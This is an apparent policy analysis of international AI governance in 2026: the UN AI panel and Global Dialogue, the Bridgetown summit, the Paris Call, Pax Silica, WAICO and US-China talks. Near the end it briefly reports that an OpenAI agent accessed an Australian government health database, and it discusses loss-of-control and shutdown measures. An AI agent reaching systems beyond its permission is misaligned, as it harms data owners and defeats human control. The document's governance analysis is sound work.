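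The panel could do better within its mandate by describing options and their likely effects, leaving the choice to governments. For the testing of frontier models, a future report might compare tests by the developer, by a public institute and by a licensed auditor, summarizing the evidence on the cost of each, the access it requires and the faults it finds. The panel admits that the evidence on such measures is thin, but showing negotiators which option has never had a proper trial would be more useful than another general appeal. Outright recommendations would be a mistake before the 2027 review, because the panel needs the votes, or at least the tolerance, of governments that disagree about what to do.

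### The route to New York and the 2027 review

On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. They must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This is a harder task than that of López and Tammsaar, who could describe the views they had heard. The Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the result goes to the review of the Global Digital Compact that September.

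The resolution does not define a common understanding, so the co-chairs have some freedom. The text could state a fact, such as that developers carry out most safety tests of their own models, or a need, such as independent testing. It could also contain a promise, such as that governments will fund joint tests by public institutes. The panel's evidence can settle the fact and support the need, but it cannot secure the promise, which depends on who pays and whose companies would have to open their models. Facts can also be hard to agree on. States that could not edit the panel's report may try to edit its findings in this text, or may fight over whether to "welcome" the report, as they did with the IPCC's report at Katowice.

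The timing is also difficult. The United Nations says the panel's next annual report will inform the May meeting. If it comes out only days before, as the first one did, it will be too late for the consultations, which must have produced most of a text by then. Williams and Cha would then have to rely mainly on the July 2026 report and the thematic briefs. AI capabilities change quickly, so ten-month-old figures on them are a poor basis for a text. The co-chairs would be wise to draw on the panel's more durable findings, such as the lack of outside verification.

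The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, has published several proposals for the process. Its January paper, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), proposed a Global AI Governance Roadmap. Governments would negotiate one framework instrument, with annexes that would bring existing initiatives together, rather than issue another declaration of principles. The annexes are a good idea because states could update a technical annex when the evidence changed without changing the main text. The ozone treaty works somewhat like this, with regular scientific reviews that let governments tighten its limits. But the plan assumed a readiness to negotiate that governments did not show in July, when the co-chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

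By September the Center on International Cooperation was more cautious. In its *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij writes that including every country makes the result legitimate but also pulls the text towards the lowest common denominator. He thinks the months between the two meetings will determine whether broad participation turns into political agreement.

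The Center on International Cooperation also argues, in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), that the panel and the Dialogue are most valuable together, and that Williams and Cha can use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" when they plan the consultations and the structure of the May meeting. The main current link between the two is the panel's duty to present its findings at each Dialogue, which by itself leads only to an hour of speeches.

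The co-chairs could take some simple steps to link the panel's findings more closely to the negotiations. They could publish each proposed theme together with the panel's findings on it, and invite a panel member to answer questions before each round of consultations. When delegates disagree about a fact in a draft sentence, they could send the sentence to the panel and ask for a short written answer on how strong the evidence is. This would fit the panel's mandate, since members would check facts without taking part in the bargaining. The co-chairs would have to publish both the question and the answer, or governments would suspect that somebody had picked only the convenient findings.

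In September 2027 the Assembly can decide whether to continue, change or end the panel and the Dialogue. A government that considers them a waste of money will ask what they have achieved, and an agreed text from May would be the obvious reply. This gives the co-chairs an incentive to produce something all states can sign, even if it says very little, and gives the panel's opponents a reason to keep substance out of the text. A short text would make a better case for renewal if it contained one or two findings that changed what governments were willing to do.

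### The Bridgetown summit and Guterres's call

On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) writes in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and excluded military uses of AI.

At the close, Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that it would cover common safety measures and testing methods, clear standards, minimum transparency, and independent oversight of the most advanced models. Countries that lack the means to apply these measures would get help. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports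 that he wants governments to develop the framework within a year. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and for evaluations and terms that countries can compare.

Gill had played down the legal side in advance. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said of the framework, which countries could use to build their own national arrangements. That makes it easier for countries to accept, but also makes it easier for them to do so without acting on it. Independent oversight is the hardest element to reconcile with this description, because an overseer who cannot require a company to hand over a model or its test results depends on the company's goodwill.

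The deadline falls in November 2027, about two months after the review of the Compact begins. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit a timetable that no government has formally accepted. The simplest course would be to agree on the framework's scope in the common understandings in May and settle the details during the review. If the two processes run separately, small delegations will have to cover both.

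The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, according to Xinhua, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed that regions share pools of AI processors to give each country a basic level of computing power. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

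Mottley had a more concrete idea. Asked whether her government should be able to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency, she said it should and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, suggested by video that companies should accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety he had sponsored that month, before they could sell in a market. A small state cannot inspect a company in another country, but it can set terms as a customer, especially if its neighbours set the same ones. The panel could help by assessing whether cutting off access would work in practice, for example when a hospital or a bank relies on the model.

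### Tracing five findings

A rough way to test whether governments listened to the panel is to look for specific findings in later texts and grade what happened to each one. A finding is *absent* if the text does not repeat it, even if the text mentions its subject. It is *echoed* if a speaker or text repeats the claim or asks for the remedy it points to. It is *used to justify a commitment* if somebody promises to do something and gives the finding as a reason. Asking others to act does not count as a commitment.

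The five findings come from the panel's presentation in Geneva and cover capacity, children, languages, testing and control. The table compares them with the four areas of convergence in the co-chairs' summary, the 29 statements from the first morning, and the demands made at Bridgetown. News reports of the Call to Action mention only investment in capacity and may understate its scope, so the last column also includes what Guterres and Mottley asked for at the summit.

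| Finding | Areas of convergence, September | Government statements, 6 July | Bridgetown, 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity is concentrated, and access alone does not bring the benefits | Echoed | Echoed; the G77 cites the report to support its requests | Echoed, in the Call to Action |
| Much of today's AI is too risky for children | Echoed | Echoed; Luxembourg refers to the report | Absent |
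| AI works well in only a few of the world's languages | Absent | Echoed, by Kenya and Guatemala among others | Echoed; Guterres cites the panel's new brief |
| Outsiders cannot properly verify developers' safety tests | Absent | Echoed, by Spain | Echoed, in the proposed framework |
| Nobody can guarantee that AI will follow human instructions | Absent | Echoed, by Georgia | Echoed, in the appeal for human control |

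Eleven of the 15 entries are echoes, four are absences, and none is a commitment. The capacity finding came closest to a commitment, because the G77 tied its requests for technology and financing to it. At a media briefing that day, another speaker cited the panel to argue for sustained investment in states' capacity, according to the United Nations transcript. But both were asking others for funding, and no donor in the texts examined here cited the panel's evidence as the reason for offering a specific sum.

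The languages entry shows why mentioning a subject shouldn't count as using a finding about it. The co-chairs' summary refers to the "linguistic" implications of AI, but that doesn't show that it drew on the panel's finding that AI serves only a handful of more than 7,000 languages. The word was already in the title of the Dialogue's first theme, and the summary's sentence would be true even if the finding were false.

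The control finding had a much weaker presence in Geneva than its grade suggests. Several governments asked for human oversight of AI, but most spoke as if they only had to decide to have it, while the panel's point is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee it technically. Only Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, came close to that point when he called aligning AI with human values the foremost task. The subject was more prominent by November. The OpenAI incident, the panel's brief on it, and a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models all came between the two meetings. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call.

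This makes it difficult to say what caused the change. The panel's brief may have helped, but a government that had read about the incident in a newspaper could have reached the same position. The panel's influence on the G7 countries' child safety commitments that summer is also unclear. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes these commitments, which include safety by design and joint measures against AI-generated abuse images. They closely match the panel's finding, but France's minister was already presenting the G7's work on children in Geneva five days after the panel published its report, and governments can hardly have negotiated it in that time.

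A small calculation shows how little an expected echo proves. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the report influenced a particular government. That government would ask for capacity-building with a probability of 95% if the report had influenced it, and 90% if not, because it has asked for years. When it does ask, the chance that the report had an influence rises to

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 31%,

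which is hardly a change. Now suppose the government says instead that at least 1,000 more languages already have what AI developers need to include them, a figure from the panel's report. If the chance of this is 40% with influence and 2% without, the result is about 90%. The inputs are invented, but the lesson for anyone tracing evidence is sound: look for unusual claims, exact figures and copied mistakes.

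Saudi Arabia's minister may have been drawing on the panel's report when he said that two countries held 90% of the world's computing power for AI. The figure equals the sum of the panel's American and Chinese shares, but this is weak evidence because he did not name the panel and the estimate had circulated before its report. Like others before him, he left out that these are shares of known computing clusters.

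Whether a finding appears in the speeches does not prove whether it influenced the talks. It can change a delegate's instructions, or persuade a government to drop an objection, without being mentioned in any speech. The areas of convergence are a summary of a summary, and López and Tammsaar would naturally have left out anything that one large delegation disputed. Ministers who spoke on the second afternoon had a night to adapt their texts and may have made more use of the science than those who spoke in the hour after hearing it. The score also depends on the choice of findings, and five findings about energy use, jobs or deepfakes would have given a different table.

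Tracing also cannot separate the panel's influence from work that was already under way. On the second day, UN agencies launched an enlarged online directory of their AI projects, with a page on training and fellowships. It listed 623 capacity-building initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one UN body, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. If the agencies coordinate better from now on, it will look like a response to the panel's finding on capacity, although the request for this mapping came from a separate UN process on the information society.

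The consultations before May offer a better test, because an observer can compare drafts of the common understandings from before and after a panel briefing to see which sentences appeared or disappeared. The observer should choose the findings in advance, record what each government is already asking for, and interview delegates afterwards about what changed their instructions. The control finding should be included, because few governments had asked for it and it would be expensive to act on. The first entry in the third grade would be a sentence in which states promise money or access for research on controlling AI and cite the panel's evidence as the reason.

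## When national interests pull against the common process

A promise to open advanced models to outside researchers would have to come mainly from the United States and China, because their companies build most of these models. The United States opposes the UN process, while China supports it but has also founded its own organisation in Shanghai. Most other governments depend on one or both countries for chips and models, which limits how much pressure they can put on either.

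### Ways to resist

A government can resist shared evidence without disputing it. It can vote against the body that produces the evidence, as the United States and Paraguay did when the General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel. A vote against the body puts the objection on record, where other states can answer it, but cannot stop the body if a majority supports it.

Governments can also keep their distance from a common process less openly, by sending junior officials. More than 60 ministers attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but Brookings reports that the United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Officials of that rank can state a position and take notes, but they can seldom agree to anything their government has not already approved.

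Withholding data does more damage to the evidence itself. In early 2021, a World Health Organization team in Wuhan asked for the raw records of 174 early COVID-19 patients, but the Chinese authorities provided only summaries. The team could still write a report, but it could not analyze for itself how those patients had caught the virus. The UN AI panel has no power to demand records from anyone, so a state can withhold them from the panel by not publishing them.

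A powerful state can also build a forum where it has more control over the agenda. China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the American-led Pax Silica are the main examples in AI, though neither exists only for that purpose.

Finally, a government can accept the science and reject the policies others think follow from it without contradicting itself. In June 2001, President George W. Bush cited a finding by the US National Academy of Sciences that human activity had caused much of the rise in greenhouse gases. In the same speech, he called the Kyoto Protocol, which would have limited American emissions, fatally flawed.

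American policy on AI looks somewhat similar. In September 2026, the United States agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, so it presumably believes that serious incidents can happen. Xinhua's 谭 reports that, the same week, the US representative told the UN Security Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. More research on the danger would probably not change this position much, because the disagreement is about who should act on the danger.

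### The American objections

The American representative asked for a vote on the AI panel in February, calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", the United Nations reports. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to Newsday, she also objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

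The objection about the mandate is legally weak. Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote cooperation on economic, social, educational and health matters. The panel produces only studies and can't license, inspect or fine anyone.

The objection is stronger as a prediction. In July the panel's co-chair asked governments to act, in September the panel raised the possibility that AI safety is a matter of collective security, and in November António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Someone who followed those months could reasonably think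 it was. But the co-chairs of the next Dialogue must get governments to agree on any common understandings, so the United States could probably restrain the process better by negotiating than by staying away.

The complaint about selection has merit, because UN officials have not said how they weighed the criteria, but it can't be the main reason for the American position. *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute, describes Kratsios's speech to the Security Council on 24 September 2025, in which he was already refusing to let the UN dictate American AI policy. The UN opened its call for candidates the next day. A more transparent selection probably would not have won the American vote, though it would have removed one American argument.

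The worry about authoritarian influence fits poorly with how the panel works. Its two Chinese and two American members all serve in a personal capacity, and no government approves its text. One of the seven domains in its July report covers human rights, information and democracy, which a body controlled by surveillance states would be unlikely to choose. The worry applies better to the Dialogue, where governments will negotiate and the Group of 77 and China has a large majority. It would also apply to the panel if the 2027 review gave governments power over its findings. The United States will have less influence over that decision if it stays out.

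American interests explain the position at least as well as the stated objections do. The representative spoke of technologies that will "determine economic and strategic competition", and any common rule on frontier models would mostly affect American companies.

The United States also needs a shared report less than other countries do. Brookings reports that under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The government's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A public assessment therefore gives the United States less new information than it gives Lesotho, and any rules based on that assessment would burden the United States more.

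Kratsios thinks countries should improve their own ability to understand and use the technology instead of relying on a global regulatory framework, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. This advice is good but incomplete. The panel's November brief on capacity-building supports part of it, but trained officials in a small country still cannot examine a frontier model unless the company lets them.

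### Summits and withdrawals

The United States has a mixed record at AI summits. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected instead that the text was too unclear on global governance and did not adequately address national security, so refusing to sign doesn't show that a government wants less safety.

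A year later, in New Delhi, the United States did sign the closing declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. Kratsios told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration was voluntary and committed its signatories to little.

The United States took part in the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but did not nominate an adviser for the second. This probably had little effect on the science, since researchers in the United States still helped to write the report and much of its evidence comes from American companies. The diplomatic loss is larger, because a British delegate who cites the report can no longer tell an American colleague that the US government's nominee read the draft.

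The US retreat from scientific bodies extends beyond AI. On 7 January 2026, the White House issued a memorandum ordering US withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES and the UN climate convention. For UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending participation and funding as far as the law allowed. The United States also left the World Health Organization that month, and is due to leave UNESCO, which helped screen the AI panel's candidates, at the end of December 2026.

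The vote against the AI panel came five weeks after the memorandum, so changes to the panel alone are unlikely to bring the United States back. But the memorandum kept the country in the ITU, which sets technical standards that matter to American companies. The American government seems more willing to stay in a body when leaving would let competitors write the specifications.

### Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile built a coalition around the AI supply chain. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and 34 other countries signed a joint statement with the United States that favours a pro-growth approach to AI. According to Brookings, the State Department has offered $1 million to $50 million for each of three projects, starting with a platform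 in Panama to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals.

Pax Silica deals with supply chains, so it does not compete with the UN AI panel as a source of scientific evidence, but it may affect what governments do with that evidence. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July said that many members wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A government that wants such reassurance will hesitate to support a UN text that Washington opposes. Several participants also doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer, because it had no public roadmap.

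A narrower agreement among nine governments followed in November. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* cites a Financial Times report that they agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Because the agreement is meant to provide security against a rival, a shared assessment that includes Chinese experts has no obvious place in it.

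### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China voted for the UN AI panel and urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China gives up little by taking this position. It appeals to the developing countries whose support China wants, and it does not require Chinese laboratories to open their models to inspection.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue ended. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing, which suggests he did not want to treat it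 as a rival.

The argument that WAICO widens access is that China has money, models and chips, whereas the UN created its panel and Dialogue without new funds and has no models or chips to give away. A ministry that needs training and a cheap model that works in its own language may get help sooner from WAICO in Shanghai than from the UN in New York.

So far, however, the evidence for this promise is limited. Participants in the Brookings discussion said the organisation had few African signatories and no Western ones, and called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build capacity by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. If so, a country can get much of the benefit without joining.

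WAICO could split the forum if it wrote its own definitions of AI incidents, safety tests and risk assessment. Delegates would then bring two baselines to the UN and have to negotiate which to use. Membership alone need not cause a split, because countries do not seem to regard these groups as exclusive. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within a few weeks. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica, although Costa Rica's ambassador had helped lead the negotiations that created the UN AI panel and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the first Dialogue.

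On present evidence, WAICO looks more likely to duplicate the UN's work than to split the membership. The risk of a split would fall further if WAICO's members agreed to use the UN panel's definitions and published what help each country received.

China is also an unusual example of a major power using shared science. The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to participants in the Brookings discussion, those categories appear in Chinese AI law and shape how harms are tracked. The remarks are anonymous, and adopting a category is easier than accepting a demanding obligation. Still, this is a more concrete use of the evidence than most of the speeches in Geneva, and no government had approved the report. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of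 artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

Russia's representative told the Security Council in September that states should decide on controls nationally and that dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to 谭. Under a strict consensus rule, any government could block a common text, and an intergovernmental format would leave little room for independent experts.

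### The governments in between

The European Union wants other countries to adopt rules like its own, but it also needs American chips and models. It joined Pax Silica in June, along with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and it has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Its leverage comes mainly from its market, because companies that want European customers must follow European rules. That leverage shrinks if companies release the best models there late or not at all.

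France wants both to regulate AI and to compete in developing it. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and models, and should be able to audit the systems it uses. He also said France meant to take part in the race to develop frontier models. A French company that trails the leading developers would gain from a rule that slowed them but lose from one that applied equally to its own next model.

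For smaller exporters, market access can matter as much as safety. If each large market has a different required test, a start-up in Nairobi may be unable to afford to sell in more than one. Chatham House suggests common evaluation methods, so that one set of results could count under several countries' rules. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible documents and incident reports, and tests in several languages. These modest aims don't require the United States and China to agree on anything else.

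Countries without large data centres also have an interest in pooling computing power. Chatham House cites Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. But safety measures can conflict with these countries' interests. A rule that kept powerful open-weight models off the market might reduce misuse, but it would also take away the models that poorer countries can run and adapt most cheaply. The UN AI panel could help by estimating both effects together, because if separate chapters cover them, each side will quote the chapter it prefers.

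### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration called the Paris Call. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* had reported in September that France was not among the first signatories of Norway and Finland's appeal for control of frontier models. The Paris Call refers to that appeal and gives more practical detail.

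The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. All three groups want to classify incidents the same way and share warnings.

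The lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adding Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but his government did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

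The repository may be the most useful promise in the text for the UN AI panel, because every evaluation that a company or institute publishes gives the panel more evidence. American companies signed even though their government did not, so a country's refusal need not cut off all the evidence from its laboratories.

The promise has some large gaps. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate or which findings are sensitive. It sets no common risk limits or deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair, but a small first step would be enough to test the signatories' intentions. If the repository is still empty by the May 2027 Dialogue, other governments will have little reason to copy the arrangement.

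The table shows where the two leading powers stand in each forum.

| Forum | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI panel and Global Dialogue | Assessment of civilian AI and exchange of views | Voted against the panel, attended at working level | Supports both |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Assessment of frontier risks | Nominated no adviser | Nominated an adviser |
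| Pax Silica | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Leads it | Outside |
| WAICO | AI cooperation and governance | Outside | Proposed and hosts it |
| Paris Call | Model evaluation, accountability and incident reports | Joined the discussion, did not sign | Did not sign |
| US-China dialogue | Risks and benefits, testing and incident alerts | Member | Member |

### Military uses and secret models

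The panel would lack some of the most important evidence even if both powers participated fully. Its mandate excludes military AI, although armed forces and civilians may use the same underlying models. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A safeguard the panel has studied in a civilian product may therefore be missing from the version an army uses, and the panel couldn't report on the difference.

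Excluding military AI from the panel's remit probably helped states to accept the panel, because few governments want outsiders discussing their weapons. But it leaves out military rivalry, one of the main reasons for haste in developing AI. A government may accept everything the panel says about loss of control and still reject a pause because it fears a rival's army more. The exclusion also gives states a reason to label projects as defence research, because they can then use the label to keep the panel away.

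Other forums cover some of what the common process leaves out. The Security Council held a briefing on AI and international security on 23 September, where Yoshua Bengio spoke. France argued that frontier AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Council can discuss weapons, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. The United States and China have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). Such communications may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but they don't give other countries any evidence.

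Governments can also add to the problem of secrecy. The American executive order creates a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency lead it and only consult the government's standards institute. Brookings notes that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days of early access beyond identifying such models. The government with the best view of frontier AI may therefore publish very little of what it learns.

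Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into hospital networks would also help attackers. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. An evaluator could then announce that a model had exceeded a danger level without revealing how the attack works. Governments would have to trust the evaluator, so it couldn't be part of a rival's security service.

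Countries outside the United States and China can collect some of their own evidence instead of relying entirely on what those two release. When an AI agent breaks into a system, the system's owner has records of what happened. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can investigate its side of that incident without US permission. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). With these, countries that build no frontier models could contribute first-hand evidence about those models.

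### When a major power stays out

The other governments can *proceed without the holdout*. This works fairly well for an assessment. The UN AI panel has American members even though the United States voted against it, and the IPCC can continue its reports without the United States. The holdout's absence also removes one source of delay, but the report gets less data and the holdout's diplomats feel free to ignore it.

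A common rule is much harder to make without the two leading powers. A limit on development that neither accepted would have covered the makers of only about 12% of the notable AI models of 2025. The remaining countries would do better to regulate what they buy and use. Even then, a rule can become fragile if a powerful neighbour ignores it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, and many of its members destroyed their stocks. But after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty.

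Negotiators could also narrow the question until the holdout has a reason to join. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This should be relatively easy to agree on, because most states have already renounced such weapons under a 1972 convention. But the convention has no inspection system, so another promise would add little unless it came with checks on AI models.

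The American-Chinese incident channel follows the same logic. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, and days later his government agreed to the channel. The two governments still use different names for their talks, "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the White House's statements and "AI Dialogue" in China's (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

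Rivals can cooperate on a question this narrow because neither has to accept anyone's authority. But the details can stay vague, and nobody else can check them. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Defining a serious incident would be a good task for the UN AI panel, and both governments could use the definition without endorsing the panel. The other 191 UN members would still need a way to hear about an incident that affected them.

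The Cold War offers a partly encouraging precedent. In 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a network to detect secret nuclear tests. Governments later quarrelled over inspections of suspected underground explosions. In 1963, they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect from abroad. They could agree on this narrower ban partly because it left out the testing they most wanted to continue. The ban reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

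Governments can also work through technical institutes. The United States helped found the international network of public testing institutes, and the Paris Call recognises its role in making results comparable. Engineers can agree on how to run a test even when their foreign ministries disagree about the UN. An agreed method also lasts longer than a speech and gives the UN AI panel better studies to assess.

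This option depends on institutes keeping their access and independence. The American order gives security agencies the lead over the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, and Brookings could not tell whether CAISI's evaluations would connect to the new process. China was not one of the network's founders. Technicians can measure how often a model helps with an attack, but they have no mandate to decide what rate is acceptable. If ministers leave that decision to them, the political dispute will continue among the technicians.

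A *smaller group* can act faster, as the Paris Call shows, and can include companies as signatories. It can also test a reporting format before 193 governments debate it. Its weakness is that its members are often states that already agree. Bahrain and Sierra Leone make the Paris group somewhat broader, but most developing countries had no part in it and may see the standards as another product of rich countries and their suppliers.

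The group would therefore need a way to grow. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the African Union, so a standard adopted there would have much wider support. It might also be much weaker, because the G20 works by consensus.

These options can work together if governments give each forum a suitable task. The UN AI panel can keep assessing the evidence for everyone, institutes can agree on tests, and a smaller group can publish results. Meanwhile, the United States and China can warn each other about emergencies. Participants in the Brookings discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's. That slightly overstates the UN's power, since it cannot make the United States and China follow its lead, but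 it could at least ask every forum to use the same definitions.

Governments should make it easy for a holdout to return. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023 before announcing its latest departure. In February it objected to the AI panel "as currently constituted", which leaves some room for it to change its position. During the 2027 review, other states could ask American diplomats which changes would satisfy them, starting with published selection records and declarations of interest. Those reforms would improve the panel even if the United States still voted no.
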